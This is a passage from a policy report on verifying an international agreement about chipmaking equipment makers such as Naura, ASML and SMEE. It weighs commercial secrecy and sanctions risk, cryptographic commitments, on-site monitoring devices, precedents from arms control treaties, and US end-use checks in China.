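If Naura declared that it had sold 40 etching tools to a small fab that American officials had never noticed, they could add the fab to the Entity List. According to CSIS, they added 140 companies, including Naura, on a single day in December 2024.

This would hurt the fab more than Naura. Once the fab could no longer buy American tools, it might buy more of its tools from Naura.

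A list of component suppliers would be more dangerous to Naura itself. It would show which parts still came from abroad, and officials could restrict the ones that Naura found hardest to replace. The United States could also put pressure on suppliers in other countries because, according to CSIS, it now controls foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. Yet records of component purchases are among the few that could reveal an undeclared machine to inspectors.

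Western companies are more afraid that a competitor will copy their machines. This harm takes longer to appear, but it is harder to undo than sanctions, which a government can lift, because ASML cannot recover a design once a rival has learned it.

China can also use records against Western companies. CSIS notes that China introduced its own version of the US Entity List in October 2024. China also restricts exports of some rare-earth technology, and a list of ASML's suppliers could show Beijing where a shortage would do the most damage. Still, Chinese toolmakers have more reason to fear this kind of targeting, because three of the four are already on the US list.

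### Ways to reveal less

An international secretariat could receive the full declarations and give governments only the totals. This would help Naura as long as the staff kept the names secret. It would also help with Article 36, since an international body is less likely than the US Commerce Department to count as foreign law enforcement.

Hiring staff from other countries would make leaks to Washington or Beijing less likely. It would also ease the American export problem, because showing a machine to a Brazilian inspector would count as an export to Brazil rather than to China. But the United States and China would probably each want some of their own people on the teams. An American who visited a fab to check one of Naura's machines would learn who had bought it, even if the secretariat kept its files secure.

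The treaty could also forbid governments from using declarations as a basis for sanctions. This would be hard to enforce, because if Washington listed a fab six months after Naura declared a sale to it, American officials could say they had found the fab in satellite images. A stricter rule might protect every declared buyer from new sanctions for several years, but Washington would be unlikely to agree, since Beijing could then shelter any fab by declaring it.

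Beijing might rely on retaliation instead. Steptoe describes another April 2026 regulation, Decree 835, which lets China put foreigners on a "Malicious Entity List" if they help carry out extraterritorial measures it considers improper. The threat might deter a consultant or company from misusing the data, but it would probably not deter the American government.

Cryptography could keep most names sealed from the secretariat as well. The toolmaker would write one entry for each machine, add a long random number to it, and run the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, there is no publicly known practical way to recover the text from its fingerprint, or to find a second text that produces the same one.

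The toolmaker would give the secretariat only the fingerprints. If inspectors chose entry 417, the company would reveal that entry and its random number, and the inspectors would recalculate the fingerprint from them. A match would show that the company had not changed the entry since filing its fingerprint.

Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of an entry by calculating the fingerprint of every likely entry. With 200 possible fabs, 50 models and 365 delivery dates, there are only 3.65 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could try them all in seconds.

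Sealed entries protect small buyers better than large ones. In the earlier example, inspectors checked 44 of 1,000 machines, which would mean opening 4.4% of the entries. A fab that had bought 100 of the machines would have about a 99% chance of appearing in the sample, but one that had bought only five would have about a 20% chance. The US government probably knows about the large buyer already, so small buyers have the greater need for protection, and this method gives them more of it.

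The protection that sampling gives weakens over time. If inspectors drew a fresh sample of 44 from the same list every year, they would have seen about 36% of the entries after ten years. Sampling gives little protection to advanced lithography machines, because inspectors would want to check nearly all of them and would soon learn, for example, who SMEE's first immersion customer was.

A fingerprint prevents the company from changing its list after learning where the inspectors are going. If they found an unexpected machine, the company would have to reveal a matching entry or admit that it had none. But a fingerprint cannot show that an entry is true or that the company has listed every machine.

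American law allows companies to send some sealed records abroad. The BIS rules do not treat sending or storing unclassified technical data as an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption and nobody intentionally stores it in certain countries, including China. An American company could therefore send encrypted records to a secretariat in Geneva, but not to a server in Beijing. The company would still need an exemption before a Chinese inspector could read any record containing controlled technology.

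Managed access is better suited to preventing copying. The host could cover a machine's working parts, turn off nearby screens and hide the labels on crates. Chemical weapons inspectors also work under rules that protect companies' confidential information. If a subsystem's serial number plate is inside the machine, an employee could hold a small camera to it while the inspector watched a screen that showed only the plate. Inspectors should choose which plates to view, because otherwise the host could prepare a few convincing fake plates.

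Covers would do little to protect a Chinese fab from sanctions. Its presence on the inspectors' route already reveals that it has the machine.

### Monitoring devices and the Nvidia summons

Some researchers would supplement visits with electronic monitoring. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose attaching network taps and power sensors to AI chips after both sides have vetted the devices. Toolmakers could adapt the idea by fitting each lithography machine with a locator to confirm that the machine had not moved and a counter to record how many wafers it exposed.

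China was hostile to a similar idea for AI chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that the American company had designed to comply with US export restrictions. The regulator feared that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). It demanded that Nvidia explain possible "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

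The regulator based its concern on claims by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia had already perfected the technology. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Two members of Congress had introduced a bill in May that would require security mechanisms to detect smuggling. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited the data security law and two other laws.

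Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials went beyond asking questions and discouraged companies from using the chips, especially for government or national security work.

China might react differently to a device it had agreed to. The American bill would have required tracking without China's consent and given Chinese engineers no right to check how it worked. The summons also came about two weeks after Washington had let Nvidia resume sales, in the middle of a wider trade dispute, and Beijing may have been glad of a reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips.

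But the regulator objected to tracking as well as remote shutdown, so removing the off switch might not be enough. A device would be easier to accept if it had no network connection and inspectors collected its readings in person. The side that built the devices could supply extras, and the other side could take apart a random sample before installing the rest.

Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or still need serious testing. Cameras at a factory gate would be simpler because they don't touch the machines. The United States would probably also object to attached devices, such as a Chinese-built sensor on a lithography machine at Intel.

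## Past treaties that inspected factories on both sides

Several treaties have placed foreign inspectors inside factories or at their gates. American and Soviet inspectors were stationed outside each other's missile plants for thirteen years. International inspectors visit private chemical plants in more than 80 countries, and a nuclear agreement requires governments to report who manufactures certain equipment. Negotiators also drafted inspection rules for laboratories and drug factories, but the United States rejected them in 2001.

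| Agreement | Were the terms equal? | Were the factories private? | Did hosts fear losing commercial secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Yes | The American one was, the Soviet one was not | Little, since both sides worried more about military secrets |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Yes in the treaty, but the US added exceptions in its own law | Mostly | Yes, but the American chemical industry supported the treaty |
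| Nuclear Additional Protocol, 1997 | No, each nuclear power accepted its own version | Some | Yes, so the text allows managed access |
| Draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, rejected 2001 | Yes on paper | Many | Yes, and the American drug industry opposed routine visits |

### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also let each country station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviets went to a Hercules company plant in Magna, Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses the two sites as its example of governments inspecting each other directly.

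Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in closed canisters, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking at a railcar. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has republished, dealt with this step by step:

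1. The host declared any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile before it reached the gate.
2. Inspectors could weigh and measure each vehicle, and had to let it go if it was too small or too light.
3. If a vehicle was big enough but the host said it held no missile, the host had to prove it.
4. If the host said it held a permitted missile, inspectors could measure the canister and use imaging equipment to see the contents. Eight times a year they could also look inside.

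The inspectors never needed to enter the assembly halls. If they wanted a photograph, their escorts took it with the inspectors' own instant camera, and each side kept a print. The host could examine all the inspectors' equipment on arrival to make sure it did nothing beyond its stated purpose. Inspectors had to keep what they learned confidential even after they left the job. Toolmakers could copy most of these rules, and the camera rule would work especially well for photographing serial plates.

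The imaging equipment caused the worst dispute. The Americans had built an X-ray system, CargoScan, at Votkinsk, and a memorandum in December 1989 had authorised the monitoring equipment and procedures at both plants. According to an official American history, also republished by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials raised concerns in February 1990 about X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. When a railcar carrying a missile came out on 1 March, they refused to let the Americans scan it. It sat under American observation for eight days while the two governments argued.

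On 9 March the Soviets announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander protested and had the canister opened so his team could look inside, as the treaty allowed. Two more missile railcars left that day without a scan. US Secretary of State James Baker complained to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the system, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

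Moscow had accepted imaging in the treaty, so agreeing to a device in principle is not enough. An agreement on toolmakers that used cameras or sensors should specify who keeps the recordings and what inspectors may do if a device is out of service. For the first missile, the Americans at Votkinsk could look inside the canister instead.

The matched sites gave each government a way to put pressure on the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk frequently brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, and American commanders often flew there to check. A nurse who worked at Votkinsk recalled that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres, had to ask a day in advance to leave, and were often refused. If Beijing confined ASML's inspectors to a hotel, the Dutch could do the same to Chinese inspectors in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters.

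A government may accept an unequal result if it gets something it badly wants. Under the treaty's equal terms, the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missile systems and the United States 846, according to the summary in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Moscow accepted this partly because it wanted the United States to remove its Pershing II missiles from West Germany, where they could reach Soviet territory in minutes.

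The pairing of Hercules, a private company, with Votkinsk, a state plant, resembles that of Applied Materials and Naura. But Hercules was a defence contractor, so the American government could require it to cooperate as part of its work. ASML sells to commercial customers around the world and could lose much more from a delayed shipment.

Chipmaking tools are also harder than missiles to monitor at a factory gate. A missile stage leaves the factory in one piece, but an EUV machine leaves ASML in about 40 freight containers, so inspectors would miss it if the rules exempted small loads. Staffing would be a problem too. If the toolmakers had 40 assembly plants between them and each needed 30 inspectors, the agreement would need 1,200 inspectors, compared with the about 100 that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses to cover the world's chemical industry.

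The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). Russia denied the charge. The disputed weapon was a cruise missile from a different Russian manufacturer, so American inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would probably not have seen it even if they had stayed. Inspectors at SMEE's gate would likewise probably miss a machine built in a Shenzhen laboratory.

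### Routine visits to private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers far more factories, most of them private. It sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules, contains chemical weapons and other toxic chemicals with little peaceful use, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk but that could also go into weapons. An agreement on toolmakers could similarly apply different rules to EUV machines, immersion machines and ordinary etching tools.

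Companies report to their own governments, which send annual declarations to the OPCW. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that these declarations cover the past year's activities and what plants expect to do in the next one. Similar forecasts from toolmakers would help inspectors plan their visits, but ASML would guard them even more closely than its delivery dates.

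Inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections by the end of August 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). That is about 170 a year since 1997. The United States and China have each hosted hundreds of OPCW inspections, but their totals are a poor measure of equal burden because they don't show how often each country's chemical companies are inspected. The American total includes many visits to the plants that destroyed the country's own chemical weapons, and China's includes visits to places where Japan left chemical weapons during the Second World War.

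The convention shares out visits better, by capping how many each country must accept. For Schedule 3 plants and other general chemical plants, a country need not accept more than three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, up to 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 sites, so one with 1,500 still gets no more than 20 inspections. The cap therefore protects countries with large industries, including China and the United States, from too many visits.

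For toolmakers, it would have the opposite flaw. A country with four declared sites could receive three visits a year, while a country with 60 could receive six. Inspectors could visit most of the first country's sites each year but only a tenth of the second's. If the first were the Netherlands and the second China, ASML would have good reason to complain. A formula based on the number of advanced machines each country produces would shift the burden even further towards ASML. Neither approach provides both equal terms and an equal burden.

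The Chemical Weapons Convention sets specific rules for protecting confidential information. Inspectors may ask only for information they need to do their job. A government can label what it hands over as confidential, and the OPCW must then limit who sees it. Every OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers them until five years after they leave. Inspectors can read some documents only at the plant. A special commission can hear disputes between a government and the OPCW about leaks.

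The rules for managed access are most detailed for challenge inspections. A host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, which resembles picking serial numbers from a list. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion that prompted the inspection.

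The American chemical industry's main trade association helped shape these rules and lobbied for the treaty. Its members had a commercial reason to want the United States to join, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. They also had less to lose than toolmakers would, because the listed chemicals are a small part of most chemical companies' business. An agreement on chipmaking tools would make Lam Research and AMEC declare their main products.

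Even so, Congress weakened the convention's terms in the United States. The implementing law of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such right. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the country, and it exempts some mixtures that contain only low concentrations of listed chemicals. If a company refuses entry, the government needs a warrant. Other countries could copy the presidential veto and the ban on exporting samples, and if China adopted the veto, it could close any fab to inspectors.

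The United States also submitted its companies' declarations to the OPCW late, in 2000, three years after the convention took effect. Until then, inspectors spent their time on other countries' chemical plants. Negotiators could avoid repeating this imbalance by starting inspections only once all the main countries that make chipmaking tools have passed their laws and filed their declarations.

The biggest difference between inspecting chemical plants and inspecting toolmakers is what an inspector can measure. A sample from a chemical plant can reveal whether workers made something forbidden, but no sample from a lithography machine will show whether it printed AI chips or phone chips last month. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as a general problem for AI agreements, because the same hardware can serve medical research or cyberattacks. Counting machines avoids part of the problem,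 since inspectors only have to establish that a machine exists and where it is.

### Reporting who makes nuclear equipment

The closest existing parallel to a toolmaker's declaration is the Additional Protocol, a nuclear agreement that covers equipment as well as nuclear material. Governments drafted this stronger agreement because Iraq had built secret nuclear facilities before the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the ones it had declared.

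The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) lists 15 kinds of manufacturing and construction that a government must declare. One is making the rotor tubes of gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, or assembling the centrifuges. The list covers important components as well as finished machines. A chipmaking toolmaker's form might similarly cover lenses and light sources. The IAEA's board can change the list on the advice of an expert group, and the change takes effect four months later. A list for chipmaking tools would need an equally quick way to be updated, since one that named only today's machines would soon be out of date.

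The nuclear declaration is much less detailed than the nine-field form discussed earlier. For each place that makes listed equipment, the government describes only "the scale of operations". It does not have to list each centrifuge or name the buyer of every rotor tube. The government reports exports in more detail, stating every quarter what listed equipment left the country, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can ask the importing government to confirm the details.

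If toolmakers followed the same rules, the quarterly reports would include ASML's sales to China, which Beijing might have to confirm, but not Naura's sales to a fab in Beijing. Inspectors would learn roughly how busy Naura's factory was, but they could not calculate a machine balance.

IAEA inspectors could not routinely visit the factory either, because the protocol bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If the agency has a question about an equipment maker's declaration, it must normally let the government explain before asking for access. Inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, and may then look around and examine production and shipping records. The government can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets. If it cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy the agency another way.

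The IAEA's staff had wanted more than this. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, record that an early proposal to verify certain imports was dropped before formal negotiations began. An agreement on toolmakers would need a similar provision, because fabs' receipts are one of the few checks on a toolmaker's own figures.

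The protocol's terms are openly unequal. Countries without nuclear weapons are supposed to accept the whole text, while the five recognised nuclear powers could choose which measures to accept and made different choices. The table is based on the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), with details from the texts and from the UK government (2024).

| Version | Duty to report on equipment makers | Inspectors' access |
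|---|---|---|
| Standard text | All makers of listed equipment | Yes, with managed access |
| United States | Same, except activities of direct national security significance | Yes, with the same exception |
| United Kingdom | Only work linked to the fuel cycle of a country without nuclear weapons | Yes, but only where such links exist |
| China | Trade and cooperation with countries without nuclear weapons | None |

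A Chinese company that made centrifuges only for Chinese plants would apparently have nothing to report. China does let the IAEA into some nuclear sites under a separate 1988 agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the country had offered 30 facilities, including a uranium enrichment plant. But China picks the facilities, and inspectors cannot use that agreement to look for undeclared ones. Beijing also points out that it was the first nuclear power to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in 2002, and the United States followed in 2009.

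The American version looks much more generous. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the United States adopted the full text to show that it would accept "the same burdens" on its commercial nuclear industry as other countries. American companies that make listed equipment report to BIS, the export control agency. If BIS also collected toolmakers' declarations, export officials would see Lam's list of Chinese customers before any inspector did.

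American companies similarly feared that nuclear treaty inspections would give domestic regulators an extra chance to look inside their plants. The U.S. Code's *Requirement for authority to conduct complementary access* therefore bars employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining inspections at private sites. A law on toolmakers could likewise keep export control officers out of the escort teams. Beijing could promise to exclude its security services, but outsiders would find that hard to verify.

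The nuclear comparison fails because the inspections would serve different purposes. The United States and China are known to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors there are not trying to find out whether they have built a bomb. The James Martin Center describes the American protocol as a way to help the IAEA develop tools for use elsewhere. Gaps in the protocol therefore do little harm. Under an agreement on chipmaking, inspectors would mainly be checking the United States and China, so the same gaps could hide the machines that mattered most.

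### Why the biological inspection plan failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, regular visits and investigations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States would not accept the 218-page draft, even with changes. His reasons are in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

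Mahley argued that the plan would neither catch cheats nor deter them. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be diverted to weapons work. Governments would declare a nearly random selection of these facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those declared. Most visits would be in the countries least likely to be making weapons.

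He also thought the visits would do companies too much harm. A plant's total capacity could reveal the size of a drug's market, and the layout of its equipment could show how a company kept its costs down. A firm could cover these things, but a rival might then accuse it of hiding something. The company could clear its name only by revealing the secret, and by then the accusation might already have hurt its business. Mahley also worried about the risk to American research on defences against germ weapons.

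The American drug industry made similar arguments. Its trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits to its members' plants, though it was more willing to accept investigations based on specific evidence of a violation. Companies particularly feared losing the microbes they had bred to make a drug. An inspector who took a sample might carry away the basis of the product, because a competitor can grow as many microbes as it needs from a few living cells.

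Inspections pose less risk to toolmakers than to drug companies. A photograph of an etching chamber might help a competitor build its own, but a stolen sample of a drug company's microbes can be grown into more. ASML can also let inspectors count its machines without showing them how the machines work, while a drug company may find it harder to prove what it makes without revealing how.

Mahley's argument about numbers also supports a toolmaker agreement. He contrasted biology with chemicals, which are made in a limited number of recognisable plants that inspectors can visit repeatedly. A lithography factory is at least as easy to recognise, and only a few companies have one. Smaller etching and deposition toolmakers are more numerous, and a secret workshop would be harder to spot, but China has dozens of equipment makers rather than tens of thousands.

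The objection to letting companies cover parts of their factories is harder to answer. If SMEE covered part of its factory floor, American politicians might treat the cover as proof of an undeclared machine. The agreement would have to state in advance what companies may cover and forbid inspectors to draw conclusions from covers that follow the rules, though politicians could still do so.

Trade disputes made the negotiations worse. Mahley complained that one delegation wanted all separate export controls dissolved once the protocol took effect, and that another government had dismissed commercial secrecy as the concern of "only a few advanced countries". Washington refused to give up its controls. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen 2001) reports that China joined a statement by the non-aligned countries after the United States rejected the protocol,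 but made no separate public comment. A chipmaking agreement would face a sharper version of this dispute, because Washington already restricts sales of the machines that inspectors would count.

### Who can refuse an inspection

Under American law, US officials decide what the national security exclusion in the nuclear protocol covers. Agencies with security interests examine each site before the government declares it. During a visit, the American leader of the host team decides whether an inspector's request fits the protocol. The IAEA can visit places that are not on the American list only with the US government's agreement. An inspector cannot independently check whether a closed room has anything to do with national security.

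China would probably ask for the same right to exclude its fabs from inspection, and the United States could hardly object to its own wording. Both sides would then have equal terms but very little inspection. Limits on closed sites like those discussed earlier would narrow the exclusion, but the American nuclear protocol has no such limits.

American caution has also limited inspections on other occasions. During the INF negotiations, the United States proposed short-notice inspections of suspect sites almost anywhere. When the Soviet Union became willing to accept them in 1987, American officials reconsidered letting Soviet inspectors into intelligence facilities and contractors' plants, and withdrew the proposal. The final treaty allowed inspections only at listed sites. Chinese negotiators could fairly cite this episode in response to any American complaint about Chinese secrecy.

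### Why nobody requests a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection in any other member's territory. The host cannot refuse, and only the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority. But the OPCW reported in October 2025 that no country had ever asked for one.

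No government requested a challenge inspection in Syria, even though there were grounds for suspicion. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Investigating through other channels, the OPCW later documented many uses of chemical weapons in the country and in some cases identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments avoid requesting challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia.

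A government that demands an inspection may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. It also invites a demand in return. If Washington demanded a visit to the laboratory in Shenzhen, Beijing could demand one to an Intel fab the next day. Both governments might prefer not to use the right, and a toolmaker agreement that relied on it would then have no working way to find undeclared machines.

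The INF Treaty offers a better model for handling ordinary suspicion. Besides the factory monitoring, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185 over thirteen years. Inspectors named the site only after they had landed, and the host had nine hours to get them there. Neither side had to accuse the other of cheating to get a visit, because both expected to use their quotas. The quota covered only listed sites, which was its weakness.

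Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest filling this gap with automatic triggers, so that unusual data about computing power would start an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. Toolmakers' records could supply similar triggers, such as the mismatch described earlier between lasers bought and machines declared. The rule should set in advance how large a discrepancy triggers an inspection, since officials would otherwise argue about each case and could suppress the awkward ones.

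A trigger also needs inspectors who will act on it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation about 47% of the time. An agreement on toolmakers would need at least the United States, China, the Netherlands and Japan. That favours an international body, though the figures only describe what governments have usually done.

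Such a body would have to hire people who can recognise a modified lithography machine, and most of them work for toolmakers or fabs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000–130,000 a year, and say the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives experienced people away. Barring inspectors from later jobs at toolmakers, as suggested earlier, would make recruitment harder still. INF inspectors faced no such barrier. According to The Moscow Times (2012), one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk later became a vice president at the arms maker Raytheon. An inspectorate for chipmaking tools would probably have to pay former staff for as long as it barred them from the industry.

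## The record of foreign inspectors and auditors in China

China admits chemical weapons inspectors under a treaty it joined, but the United States has had a harder time inspecting Chinese companies without a treaty. American export officials wanted to check what had happened to goods sold to China, and an American regulator wanted to read the files of the firms that audit Chinese companies. Beijing stalled on both requests for years, then made concessions on both in 2022. Neither dispute was about arms control, and only the Americans carried out inspections. Still, these disputes are the best available evidence of what might persuade Beijing to let foreigners check a declaration by Naura or SMEE.

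### Tracking American goods

BIS, the American export control agency, sends officers abroad to make end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, they confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine before the goods ship. In a post-shipment verification, they visit after the goods ship to see whether the buyer still has them and uses them as promised. BIS staff then rate the result favourable, unfavourable, or unverified if the officer could not complete the check. An inspector looking for a particular lithography machine in a fab would do much the same job.

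Chinese officials frustrated these visits for years. In April 2004 the two governments set out procedures for them in an exchange of letters known as the End-Use Visit Understanding. Six months later Kenneth Juster, the official in charge, said that teams were making their visits on schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diverted goods, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), a US government news report. He also said that countries could expect more flexible export licensing only if they allowed checks.

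The understanding had to be rescued more than once. In April 2006 the two commerce ministries were still calling for its "full implementation", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *United States-China High Technology and Strategic Trade Cooperation* (2006). In early 2009 China agreed to site visits for a scheme that let approved Chinese buyers receive certain American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The scheme had nearly collapsed the year before, and the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* credits the agreement with reviving it. The scheme clearly benefited Chinese buyers, and China agreed to the visits without the threat of a blacklist.

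China kept a good deal of control over American officers' visits. *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach*, the law firm Kelley Drye's summary of a December 2023 congressional report, explains that China must approve each check and that it must take place within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, American officers can often check goods for up to five years. Officials from China's commerce ministry have usually accompanied the officers on their visits.

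The 180-day limit would be a serious flaw in an agreement on chipmaking tools. If a lithography machine runs for 20 years, inspectors could visit it only during the first 2.5% of its life. A fab could show it to them in the fifth month and move it to an undeclared building in the seventh. A ministry escort is less of a problem. An inspector can still read a serial plate with an official present, though employees may be less willing to talk.

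### The threat of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Unverified List of foreign organisations that it has been unable to check. A listing makes American goods harder to buy, though it is not an accusation. In February 2022, the bureau's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added 33 Chinese organisations, including SMEE.

That October the agency raised the penalty. Under *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an organisation could go on the much harsher Entity List because its government kept blocking a check, even if the organisation had done nothing wrong. According to BIS's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023), BIS could put an organisation on the Unverified List if its government had not allowed a check within 60 days of the request.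 After another 60 days without a check, BIS would begin moving it to the Entity List.

Ten weeks later BIS took 26 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List because it had verified them. It had added 11 of the 26 only that October, including Beijing Naura Magnetoelectric, a Naura subsidiary. It removed another 27 in August 2023, a week before the two governments announced a new group to exchange information on export enforcement. Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS official, told the Senate that China had allowed no checks for over two years before the policy and more than 130 in the year after it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

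The threat was probably a little less effective than Kurland's account suggests. On the day the policy took effect, BIS removed nine Chinese organisations from the Unverified List because it had verified them. It had added seven of them in February, so some checks had apparently gone ahead before the new penalty was announced. The ordinary listing may already have been working, and China's pandemic controls may explain part of the earlier gap. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, agreed that the commerce ministry had become "more forthcoming", but said he had seen such changes of attitude before and did not know how long this one would last (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*, 2022).

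The same threat failed against Russia. In December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because the Russian government was still blocking checks. Sanctions had already cut Russia off from most American technology, so its government had little reason to give in, while Chinese companies still had a lot to lose.

The case of SMEE, China's main lithography company, would worry anyone in Beijing who was considering an agreement on toolmakers, because China cooperated with an inspection of the company and it still came under heavier sanctions. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) includes SMEE among the 26 organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had verified. BIS put SMEE on the Entity List the same day, for reasons that, according to its *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), had nothing to do with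 a blocked check. The two decisions are consistent, because an end-use check establishes whether a company can account for its American goods, while American officials had wider worries about Chinese chipmaking.

Washington also can no longer make SMEE, Naura and SiCarrier cooperate by threatening to put them on the Entity List, because all three are already on it. It could offer to take them off or relax the restrictions. That would be closer to the bargains of 2004 and 2009, but Washington would have to give up much more than it does when it makes a threat.

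### Visits that nobody made

Beijing has not caused every failure. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed five years of post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong.

| US fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.57 million | 84 |
| 2021 | 2.07 million | 84 |
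| 2022 | 2.02 million | 62 |
| 2023 | 1.91 million | 238 |
| 2024 | 1.79 million | 174 |

The American fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022, so the jump coincides almost exactly with the new policy. But the figures count verifications that BIS approved, whether or not anyone carried them out, and BIS may have asked for more visits once it expected China to agree. Counting approvals also helps explain how there could be 84 verifications in 2021, when Kurland said China was allowing none. Hong Kong probably explains the rest.

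Of the 642 verifications, 99 stayed open for months or years. In 23 of these cases, involving goods worth about $1.75 million, no officer had made the visit. In another 13, BIS staff had an unsatisfactory result but did not put the Chinese company on the agency's internal watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the agency's computer system cannot send reminders. In its reply of May 2026, BIS disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate but accepted both recommendations for closer supervision.

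The auditors stressed that BIS verifies far less than 1% of exports to China. That total includes every kind of export, most of which needs no licence, so the low share matters less for toolmakers than it might seem. In the earlier example, inspectors needed 44 checks to have a 90% chance of catching a toolmaker that had misplaced 50 of its 1,000 machines. With 174 visits a year, they could check almost four toolmakers of that size. An inspectorate for chipmaking tools would not need a huge staff, though its staff would have to follow up on what they found.

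Washington has begun to pay more attention to these checks. Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* explains that President Trump signed a law requiring the Commerce Department to report on them to Congress every year. A House bill described in FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) would post export control officers at American diplomatic missions to carry out inspections. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027. But IAPS points out that inspections in China need permission from the state authorities, and more American officers would not change that.

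### Opening the auditors' files

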